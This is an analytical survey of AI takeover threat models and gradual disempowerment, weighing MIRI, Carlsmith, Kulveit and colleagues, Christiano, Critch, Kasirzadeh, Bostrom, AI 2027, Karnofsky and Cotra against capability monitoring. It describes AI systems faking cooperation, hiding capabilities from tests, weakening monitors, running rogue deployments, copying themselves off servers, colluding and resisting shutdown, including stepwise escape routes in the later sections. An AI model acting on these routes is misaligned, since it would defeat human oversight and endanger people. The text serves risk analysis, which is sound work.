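Sotala's argument leaves open that the missing routes could be added to the list one at a time. MIRI's argument is meant to rule this out for systems far more capable than humans. Two of MIRI's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* in the book's online supplement explains the idea with the chess program Stockfish. A human player can easily predict that Stockfish will win but can't predict its moves, since that would require being at least as good at chess.

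On this view, someone who predicts an AI takeover but can't say how it would happen is in the same position as the chess player, and not knowing how is no evidence against the prediction. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that humans cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are. The proof doesn't establish that the system will win.

People might not recognise a winning plan even if they saw it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they don't know the physics that makes it work. Yudkowsky allows an exception for very simple domains such as tic-tac-toe. Even a flawless machine can't beat someone who has learned to force a draw, because people can work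 out the whole game, which they can't do for the real world.

MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* argues that people could think of a hundred new ways for a superintelligence to attack and still miss most of them. The AI could also prepare many attacks at once, and only one would have to work.

Disjunctive models, in which any of several routes can lead to takeover, support part of this case. If a critic shows that an AI could not build a certain weapon, the total probability of takeover falls by no more than the probability of that route, and by less if the AI would have used another route instead. So a forecaster can reasonably be more confident of takeover than of any particular account of how it would happen.

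But this doesn't make the total high. To argue that it is high, MIRI relies on the size of the AI's advantage. At minimum, MIRI pictures a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, fitting about two hundred years of thinking into every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to need fewer.

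Critics doubt that such an advantage would be enough. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* calls chess a poor model and says large social systems are probably too complex for anyone, however clever, to control perfectly. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a superhuman player can lose from a bad enough starting position. It puts the chess program AlphaZero at about 3500 rating points and a pawn at about 200, and estimates that AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen, far below a grandmaster. The 1500 figure is extrapolated from the value of a pawn, so it's weak evidence even about chess.

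The complexity objection also sets too high a standard, because an AI would not need perfect control. As Sotala notes, expert players of most games can't calculate a winning strategy from the first move, but they beat novices by adapting better as the game goes on. The starting position matters more, since humans begin with control of the factories, the armies and the power switches. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

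### General ability as the intermediate capability

A takeover may still require an intermediate capability even if MIRI is right that its means can't be foreseen. The unforeseen routes are open only to a system far more capable than humans, and that level of capability could be measured in advance, just as a chess novice who can't guess Stockfish's next move can still look up its rating before the game.

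In *The Problem*, MIRI calls technological innovation a "strategically critical ability" and expects it to let a superintelligence defeat humanity, much as a modern army would defeat an 11th-century one. MIRI also describes the persistent pursuit of goals as very close to necessary for superintelligence. This argument counts against relying on lists of specific skills such as hacking and pathogen design. For the scenarios it covers, it supports the claim that there is one chokepoint, which is very high general ability.

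This chokepoint would be hard to use as a warning sign. Nobody knows how much general ability is enough, and MIRI thinks the point of no return is difficult to predict. It also expects a superintelligent adversary to hide its full capabilities until it can strike decisively, which would make test scores least reliable when they matter most. MIRI instead wants governments to monitor what goes into building such a system, by tracking the relevant hardware and restricting advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored locations, so that they could halt it.

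Watching only for superhuman general ability would also miss some routes outside MIRI's argument, so tests for specific skills would still be worth running. Sotala's crucial capabilities could appear in a system that is mediocre at most things. Yudkowsky himself notes that an AI less competent than humans overall can still surprise them if it searches among options they find hard to explore.

### If takeover is difficult

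How easily an AI can switch routes depends on how many good routes it has. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher behind the six-condition model of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, thinks the classic arguments by Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume a great many. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he sets out what an AI would need in order to attempt a takeover rationally:

- **Agency:** it can make plans, its behaviour follows from them, it sticks to them, and the plans it considers include taking over.
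- **Motivation:** it cares about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to take power and use it.
- **Incentives:** its best takeover plan looks better to it than its best peaceful alternative.

An AI's incentive to attempt a takeover depends on how satisfied it would be with the peaceful alternative, how much it wants what a takeover would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

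Most of this matters little in the classic arguments, which assume an AI that could take over very easily in many different ways. Such an AI has little reason to worry about failure, since it almost never fails. Its inhibitions hardly matter either, because if it refuses to lie or kill, it can find a route that involves neither, or at least neither by its own definition. Even a slight preference for having taken over is then enough to motivate it to do so.

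If takeover is less easy, the AI's chance of success and its dislike of particular routes both matter again. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at −100 and its best peaceful option at 90. With a 99% chance of success, an attempt is worth 98, so the AI goes ahead. With a 90% chance, an attempt is worth only 80, so the AI chooses the peaceful option. It also chooses the peaceful option if the chance is 99% but the only remaining route involves deceiving people, which it dislikes enough to subtract 20, because the attempt is then worth 78.

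So a defender may not need to block every route if the remaining ones are too risky for the AI or involve things it is unwilling to do. This makes an incomplete list much more useful, but only if developers can give an AI inhibitions that hold up in practice. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question how well they can shape an AI's motivations.

In a later essay, Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent AI could become able to take over easily, especially if progress is fast, but he thinks people should try to prevent this and may well succeed. It looks harder to avoid a broader problem, where humans come to depend on AI systems in general not seeking power, or on active efforts to restrict their options, even if no single system could take over alone.

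Carlsmith's agency conditions apply to every deliberate takeover he considers, but an alarm tied to them would probably have gone off already. Companies want AI that can carry out long projects, and he thinks existing agents already meet many of the agency and motivation conditions.

### When a person supplies the missing ability

An AI might not need to do its own planning. If a model were very good at hacking and manipulation but couldn't form a long-term plan, an intelligence agency could write the plan, decide when to act and when to hide, and give the model one task at a time. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shows how this division of labour can work without AI. The worm had no goals or understanding of strategy, and people spent years planning the operation.

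The agency and the model together still have every necessary capability, but a dangerous-capability evaluation usually tests only the model. A low score for planning would be accurate here but give false reassurance.

TakeOverBench's map lists long-horizon planning, AI development or both for each of its four takeover scenarios. If people can supply the planning, monitoring those two capabilities would no longer cover every scenario. Monitors could track cyber-offence instead of planning in the scenarios about weapons and persuasion. In the scenario where AIs in powerful positions collude, the other listed capabilities are situational awareness and political strategy, and people could supply much of those too. That scenario would then depend mostly on the access the AIs already have through their positions.

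If the people directing the AI stay in charge, however, the result is a human seizure of power, not an AI takeover. It becomes an AI takeover if they lose control of the system or deliberately hand it power. The AI would then have to keep that power against people who wanted it back, which might require the planning ability it lacked at the start. A human accomplice can therefore delay when an AI needs to plan for itself, perhaps until it is too late for a test of that ability to help.

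Human involvement also gives investigators more to look for. People who direct an AI have to communicate with each other, pay for computers and issue instructions, and each of them can supervise only so many copies. Police and intelligence services have long experience with conspiracies of this kind. Evaluators can also adapt by giving a model an expert's plan and testing whether it can carry out the steps. Several of the tests Karnofsky proposes already pair people with a model, though mostly to find out how much the model helps them.

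## The case that control can be lost with no decisive step

Most of the routes described so far involve an AI system, or the people directing it, trying to take power. Gradual disempowerment can happen through many separate decisions to replace people with AI, without any such attempt, so tests for hacking or weapons design might give no warning of it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that steady improvement in AI could permanently disempower humanity, even if no system makes a sudden leap in ability or plots against anyone. They describe how this could happen in the economy, culture and the state.

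### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues call a social system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They claim only that two things keep today's systems from drifting too far from this, not that the systems do it fully or fairly. People steer the systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work, so they can't neglect people completely. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is probably the more important of the two, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

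Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. So people produce most goods and services, mainly for other people, who can pay for them mainly because they work too. If AI did the work instead, most of the money would no longer go to workers. They would have less to spend, companies would have less reason to make what workers want, and a strike would achieve little.

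Earlier machines didn't have this effect because they left people with something else to do. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide which sums are worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over those decisions too. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. People also have less reason to spend years training for a job they expect to disappear, which leaves employers with fewer skilled applicants and more reason to automate.

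The argument about culture relies on a theory that beliefs, customs and stories evolve. Some spread even though they harm the people who hold them, but the harm has had a limit, because an ideology that destroyed its followers would have nobody left to pass it on. That limit disappears if AI systems write, select and circulate most of what people read. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney is only a partial example of culture evolving without people, though, because it did little damage and people did much to spread it.

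States have depended on people for taxes, administration and military service. A government that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. AI could do all of these jobs, and a government might prefer it because AI that worked as intended wouldn't take bribes or build a rival power base.

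Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

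Neither form is permanent by definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilisation could fail, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Meeting the second condition is the closest thing to a decisive step in a gradual scenario. There must be a last moment when people could still reverse the process, but they might not notice it at the time.

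### A state that lives on AI profits

Taxation shows how the mechanism could work in practice. The points that Kulveit and colleagues make about it fit together into a chain:

1. Companies replace most of their staff with AI, so the government collects much less tax on wages.
2. The government taxes AI profits instead, and uses some of the money to support people who have lost their jobs.
3. Citizens now depend on the government for their income, while the government depends on AI companies for its own.
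4. Spending on education no longer pays for itself through a more productive workforce. Ignoring voters also costs less, since they can't threaten to stop working or paying taxes.
5. People who object can still protest, but the government can use AI surveillance and automated police to stop them.
6. Ministers rely on AI to advise them, draft legislation and interpret it, until they have little real control either.

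Elections could continue throughout. Whether the result counts as an AI takeover depends mostly on who gives the orders at the end. If a small group of ministers and company owners still did, most people would have lost power to other people rather than to AI.

The main evidence for the middle of the chain comes from rentier states, which fund themselves from sources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that a government can become more independent of its people when it needs less from them. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich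 and their governments spend heavily on their citizens, so they are better examples of relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say.

Oil states also still employ people as soldiers and officials, so we can't learn from them what happens when a government needs nobody. Nor is the outcome inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that a country with strong institutions might go through the first three steps without reaching the fourth.

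A tax on AI could help people but also make the chain more likely. *Position* recommends that governments pass one soon, before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue, partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors. But they warn that redistribution protects people's incomes by making them more dependent on the state, just as the state also comes under pressure to become less responsive to them.

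### How losses spread between domains

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections people usually expect to keep the economy, culture and the state in check can also carry harmful influence. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both legislation and public attitudes. An AI company could do the same, then spend the profits from favourable laws on more lobbying.

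Fixing one domain can also weaken another. If a government controls AI-generated media to protect its citizens, it gains power over what they read. If a country gives voters more direct control to protect them from the government, whoever shapes their opinions gains power instead.

*Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper on AI and culture, claims that the losses start in culture. It argues that people form their values through culture, so a distorted culture leads to bad politics, then to bad economic regulation, and then to faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. If this were right, culture would be a chokepoint for gradual disempowerment, and monitoring could concentrate there. But the tax chain begins with companies replacing their staff, and Kulveit and colleagues describe influence running in both directions between every pair of domains. *Memetic Capture* cites the political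 effects of social media algorithms as evidence. Even if those effects are as large as it claims, they show only that culture is one possible starting point.

### Two earlier accounts

Researchers had described slow losses of control before. *What failure looks like*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), sets out two ways that things could go wrong. The first arises because AI is better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they can't. The second is more like a sudden takeover, because AI systems seek influence and eventually come into conflict with humans.

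Suppose a city wants less crime and asks an AI system to reduce the number of reported crimes. At first the system helps the police prevent crimes, and the number falls. Later it starts discouraging people from going to the police, because that lowers the number even more. The figures keep improving while the city gets more dangerous. If the same thing happens with company profits, approval ratings and customer satisfaction, society could become very good at raising its scores while losing the ability to get what the scores were meant to measure.

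In the comments under the post, Christiano explains why this could be hard to notice. He thinks developers could probably train AI to avoid obvious harm, for example by having it take actions that it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable. But the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and to see the problem, people would have to understand facts too complicated for them to follow.

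He also says that this phase might be short. He expects AI progress to be very fast by then, so a takeover by robots could follow within about a year. He focuses on the earlier phase because that is when people could still have prevented the catastrophe. His first failure may therefore well end in a decisive step, but an alarm at that step would come too late.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical in which software firms sell an AI assistant that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The assistant proves able to do most of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind their competitors. Automated companies in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it,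 and most of their employees leave with generous retirement packages.

For a long time, the web looks like a success. It sells people many cheap goods, so nobody can easily prove harm in court. The companies stop using human-run banks, which are too slow for them, and this leaves regulators with no paper trail. By the time people agree that the companies aren't acting in humanity's long-term interest, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies keep using up or destroying farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

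Critch then changes the details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Some people ask their governments to close the web down, and the governments find they can't do so without a civil war. The ending is the same each time, because competition pushes every company and country in the same direction. Critch compares such a process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter who is in front.

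In Critch's story, if one company refuses to automate, a competitor takes its customers. This substitution doesn't require anyone to look for another route, as a planner does when it can't hack a bank and tricks an employee instead. Blocking a single company or AI system may therefore change very little, and Critch argues that reducing the competitive pressure could sometimes be easier.

### Many small harms and one shock

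In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which one event, usually the work of a superintelligence, causes the catastrophe by itself. Climate change is similar to the accumulative case, since each emission of greenhouse gas makes little difference but the total can be disastrous.

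Her main example, set in 2040, is the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals hack internet-connected fridges and mirrors to steal people's identities. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and trade has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one.

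Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In Kasirzadeh's perfect storm, the economy and the state stop working, whereas in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, they may work extremely well but no longer serve people. Nobody is in charge after the perfect storm, so it would be an existential catastrophe but not an AI takeover. Like the catastrophes Sotala describes, though, it could make a later takeover easier.

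Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites Covid-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but societies recovered from it, so it is much weaker evidence that shocks cause permanent collapse.

### What these accounts require of AI

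Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment needs no single transformative advance in AI and no deliberate action by AI systems. Their argument still requires capable AI, because it assumes "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", which is a very demanding condition. Ordinary office software has been in use for decades without making workers, voters and soldiers unnecessary, because it can't do most of what they do.

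The four accounts assume quite different abilities.

| Account | What AI must be able to do | Listed dangerous capabilities involved | How people lose control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Almost every human job, better or more cheaply | None in particular | Institutions stop needing people |
| Christiano's first failure | Pursue measurable goals so well that people can't judge the results | None in particular, though misleading people would raise many scores | People can't tell that the scores have stopped meaning anything |
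| Critch's production web | Manage companies, write software and run factories without people | Operating without human maintainers | People depend on the companies and can't shut them down |
| Kasirzadeh's perfect storm | Replace workers, manipulate people, attack power grids and help to design pathogens | Persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons development | Society collapses after a shock |

The usual tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, persuasion and pathogen design, would detect several of the abilities involved in Kasirzadeh's perfect storm scenario, including those used in the attack that sets off the collapse. Her general hypothesis is harder to cover with such tests, because a fragile enough society could collapse after a natural disaster or an ordinary financial crisis. But the perfect storm, her best-known scenario, doesn't show that people could lose everything without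 any AI system having a recognisably dangerous ability.

The production web needs industrial self-sufficiency. Of the five lists compared earlier, only the one in RAND's extinction study includes that capability. It would also be a late warning, because automated companies would already run much of the economy by the time it appeared. Critch also describes a faster version, in which automated organisations set up news sites to influence companies, develop their own AI and send armed drones to pressure heads of state, all in a little over a year. That version involves several of the listed capabilities, but the slower versions suggest that the web could form without them.

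The clearest cases that need no discrete dangerous capability are therefore Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and Christiano's first failure. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, AI must be good at ordinary work, and people give it the access it needs when they use it for that work.

Control may also be lost with less AI ability than full automation requires. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, points out that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient, and their output reflects human values less well than the work of people on their own, important work could drift away from those values while people still have jobs. However, this stage doesn't break the tie that Kulveit and colleagues think matters most, because a worker who accepts everything the assistant suggests still earns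 a wage, pays tax and can go on strike.

The existing tripwire for automated AI R&D might give some warning of the later stage, when institutions could do without people. Karnofsky expects AI to automate AI research before most other fields, and if he is right, the tripwire would be triggered before that stage. But the safeguards tied to it are mainly meant to keep a powerful model secure and under its developer's control. They wouldn't stop a bank or a ministry from buying the model and using it as the developer intended.

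### Resistance and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička's (2026) main objection to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues is that people in their scenarios put up surprisingly little resistance. He says that they include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that slows it down, such as protest, regulation and political conflict. They also treat society as a largely passive recipient of technology, when people have often fought over who benefits from it.

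Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, when farm workers destroyed threshing machines. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks workers displaced by AI may organise more effectively than past workers did, since many are highly skilled. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, and radicals who have lost their jobs or independence to it. AI companions could add to both sides, because some people will become attached to them and others will resent their influence.

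Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies, so each might respond to mass unemployment differently. People might even react to the expected arrival of very powerful AI strongly enough to change how it develops or to stop it. Jedlička calls this a social singularity. If many people believed a prediction of disempowerment, their reaction could keep it from coming true.

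He overstates how one-sided the scenarios are. Kasirzadeh's diagram of rising risk includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances, regulation and revolt before arguing that these may fail. Both accounts describe how disempowerment could happen, but he is right that they give little reason to think the forces pushing people out would be stronger than the opposition.

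However, Jedlička's own examples are mixed evidence. The Luddites and the Swing rioters show that people resist, but the looms and threshing machines stayed, and he notes that the direct impact of such episodes was often short-lived. The screenwriters had more leverage because studios still needed their scripts. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI would remove this kind of leverage, so resistance would work best early, when most people might see little reason for it. In their simplified model, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse only later.

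Differences between countries would help only if the more cautious ones could stay cautious despite competition from the others. In Critch's scenario with automated banks they can't, and Kulveit and colleagues likewise worry that countries whose citizens have the least power could end up with the most powerful economies. But a country can lag economically for a long time without losing its independence, so competition may put less pressure on countries than these scenarios assume.

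Jedlička concedes that some paths could end in disempowerment, that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades, and that societies may not keep correcting themselves as they have in the past. He also thinks a gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

If he is right about the conflict, many gradual scenarios would contain a decisive step. Someone would have to defeat a large part of the population or make revolt hopeless, and would probably need mass surveillance and automated weapons. People can identify those capabilities in advance and monitor them. The scenarios without such capabilities to monitor are the ones in which most people stay fairly content until it is too late.

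### Whether aligned AI would correct the drift

If AI systems do what their users want, people could also ask them whether society is heading somewhere bad and what to do about it. Carl Shulman makes a similar argument in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He thinks people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would undo most harms of the kind Christiano describes, such as social media feeds that manipulate people into clicking. If they had already lost the power to do this, they would soon lose nearly all control. Shulman therefore expects one of these extremes rather than a long decline.

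YouTube's recommendation system at first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to take more account of what viewers said they valued. Nothing in the software obstructed the change. Any account of losing control to AI systems that don't seek power therefore has to explain why people couldn't simply fix them, as YouTube did.

Christiano can reply that his scenario describes what happens if people fail to align AI with their intentions, and he thinks they will most likely succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they fail, partly aligned AI may be little help, because it could also pursue the wrong goal when asked to fix alignment. People would have to check its proposals, but in Christiano's first failure they can no longer tell a good result from one that only looks good.

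Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs a different reply, since they expect the drift to continue even if every AI system does what it is told. A lobbyist's AI would help the lobbyist, and a minister's AI would help the minister stay in office. Aligned AI would make it easier for citizens to see what was happening, but it would also strengthen the people who profit from the drift. Noticing the drift may not be enough to stop it. In Critch's story, everyone eventually understands the problem but still can't shut the companies down.

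A company with aligned AI could, however, automate just as thoroughly as its competitors and then spend its profits as its human owners wished. Competition would take control away from those owners only if keeping humans in control put a company at a disadvantage, such as the time it takes to consult them or to wait for a human-run bank. The production web could remain under human control indefinitely if that disadvantage is small, but if it is large, the companies that consult their owners least will grow fastest. None of these accounts estimates how large it would be, although much of the disagreement depends on it.

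Ownership would protect only a minority, since most people don't own much of any company. Even owners might not be safe for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs.

Their proposals for correcting the drift include better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They believe intervention is still possible, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. An AI delegate could probably achieve most for people who still have something to bargain with, such as the ability to strike or taxes the government needs.

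## What published sudden-takeover scenarios depend on

Capability tests have little to detect in a slow drift, where AI mostly does the work its users want. They should be more useful against a sudden takeover, because an AI system that seizes power has to do something no user asked for. Eight scenarios published from 2014 to 2026 are detailed enough to check whether the AI has to do the same thing in each.

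### One system outgrows everyone else

The classic story comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, divides it into four phases:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI" that gets steadily better at helping them improve it.
2. The AI takes over most of the work of improving itself and rapidly becomes far more intelligent.
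3. It makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative, and escapes human control if it needs to.
4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset so that nobody can resist.

Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An AI has one of these superpowers only if it is substantially better at that skill than the rest of civilisation combined. It doesn't need all six at the start. The scenario depends mainly on self-improvement, because an AI that is excellent at AI research could give itself the others.

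The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a superintelligence's power would match its intelligence. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that the much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect, and asks whether a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, much cleverer but not in control of us.

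An observer could measure how much of the research the seed AI was doing, but would learn much less from its behaviour. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, people have come to believe from years of experience with driverless cars and military robots that smarter AI is safer. The researchers test their new system in a sandbox, get excellent results and let it out. Bostrom calls what follows the treacherous turn, in which an AI that cooperated while it was weak strikes once it is strong. The AI might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the failure trust their next system too much.

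*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a similar story with dates, companies and governments. It has two endings, and the worse one goes roughly like this:

1. By mid-2027, AI agents do most of the research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and make progress ten times faster.
2. OpenBrain ends up with Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher with the wrong goals.
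3. The company finds evidence of the problem but carries on, partly because it is in a race with China.
4. Agent-4's successors win the government's trust, and the United States uses them to industrialise quickly and build huge numbers of robots.
5. In mid-2030, the AI releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone.

Automated research matters most here too, but a human decision matters almost as much. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts that in the better ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. The models are the same in both endings until the endings diverge, so a capability test at that point would give the same result.

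In *AI 2027*, people inside OpenBrain could have seen research speeding up and the evidence against Agent-4. Later there is very little to see, and in 2030 trust in the AI grows with every week that passes without obvious treachery. By the time the AI uses its bioweapon, it has captured the government so thoroughly that the government is unlikely to shut it down. Signs of weapons design would therefore appear only after the AI had already won.

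The weapon comes much earlier in the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fictional company trains an AI called Sable, which forms its own plans in reasoning that its developers can't read. It copies itself onto outside computers, makes money and finds human helpers. Then it releases an engineered virus that leaves many survivors with cancer. People turn to AI for treatments and to robots for labour, and so supply the computers and machines that Sable needs. Sable becomes vastly more intelligent only after that.

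Sable's takeover depends mainly on the virus, which gives people an urgent reason to hand over resources. Before the virus was released, the developer might have noticed copies of its model being transferred off its servers, and a laboratory might have questioned an odd order. Yudkowsky and Soares offer Sable as an illustration, and a real takeover would probably go differently if, as they argue, a superintelligence's means are unpredictable.

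### Strength in numbers

An AI might not need to be smarter than people if there were enough copies of it. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Karnofsky estimates how many there could be. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run

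10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of AI work,

or about 300 million years. The company could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

The figures come from a forecasting framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assume that human-level AI arrives around 2036. They are rough, but the conclusion would hold even with a tenth as many copies, which would still be a workforce of 30 million.

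In Karnofsky's main version, companies spread these AIs throughout the economy. The AIs mostly behave well and wait, since people could still shut down the places where most of the servers are. To be safe from that, they need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories undisturbed. They could get one in several ways:

- by persuading, paying or threatening people to rent it for them;
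- by exploiting security holes in a company's servers, so that they appear to be doing their jobs while using the machines for themselves;
- by defending territory with drones and weapons that people have already put them in charge of;
- by making a deal with a government.

From there they expand until they can overpower everyone else, whether with military equipment, hacking or bioweapons.

Karnofsky's scenario depends mostly on the assumption that the AIs coordinate. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves why they would do so to later posts. His post is therefore a good argument that such AIs could win, but not that anyone will build them. Before a takeover, observers might see scattered cases of AIs stealing or lying. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution,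 in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

He also considers a more cautious world, where people let human-level AI use only a tiny share of the available computers. Carl Shulman describes the rest as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI could hack into enough servers to copy itself, recruit a few people and earn money to rent more machines. From outside, this might look like a group of traders renting servers. The AI can't start without hacking in this world, whereas hacking is only one option when AIs are everywhere.

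### A breakdown that people can't recover from

Christiano's second failure doesn't require a superintelligence or a central command. In this scenario, some AI systems develop a tendency to seek influence during training, because behaving well in training is a good way to gain influence. They are useful, so companies and governments rely on them more and more. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company might run off with its investors' money, or a law enforcement system might resist being switched off.

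People fix these problems one at a time, but society eventually depends on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes some systems malfunction, and their failures spread to others. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards. In a bloodless version, military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

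Takeover becomes possible mainly because society grows more dependent on AI. The AIs can be the same before and after the point of no return, but by then society can no longer manage without them. An observer could measure this change, for example by finding out how long a hospital or power company could run with its AI switched off. Small failures would also be a warning, but Christiano points out that if people are good at catching them early, they may never see a medium-sized failure alarming enough to prompt a serious response.

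### A takeover that starts inside an AI company

Cotra, now at METR, helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. She describes what they found on Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. In August 2026 she set out how a later group of agents might go on to take over:

1. Agents establish a rogue deployment inside an AI company, which means that they run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.
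2. They weaken the security and monitoring systems that could expose them.
3. They draw newer and more capable models into the group and try to make sure that those models share its interests.
4. The company hands over more of its work to AI, until the group controls its operations and the development of future models.
5. Governments and militaries depend on the company's AI by then, and the group uses this to seize hard power.

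Cotra thought agents would probably be able to establish a rogue deployment within about six months. That is a much weaker claim than predicting a takeover within six months, because the remaining steps need people to cooperate unknowingly.

The takeover depends mostly on the group staying hidden. If the company discovers the group early, it can switch off the computers, but every new model the group recruits makes discovery less likely. Early signs, such as computing power that nobody can account for or logs that don't match what the agents did, would be on the company's own machines. Outsiders would see very little unless the company gave them access. Cotra worries that future agents will hide their activity better, and that companies could play down what they find.

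### Coups and chaos

People could use many of the same means to take over themselves. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power without the broad support that past coups have needed, because obedient AI could replace anyone who might refuse to take part.

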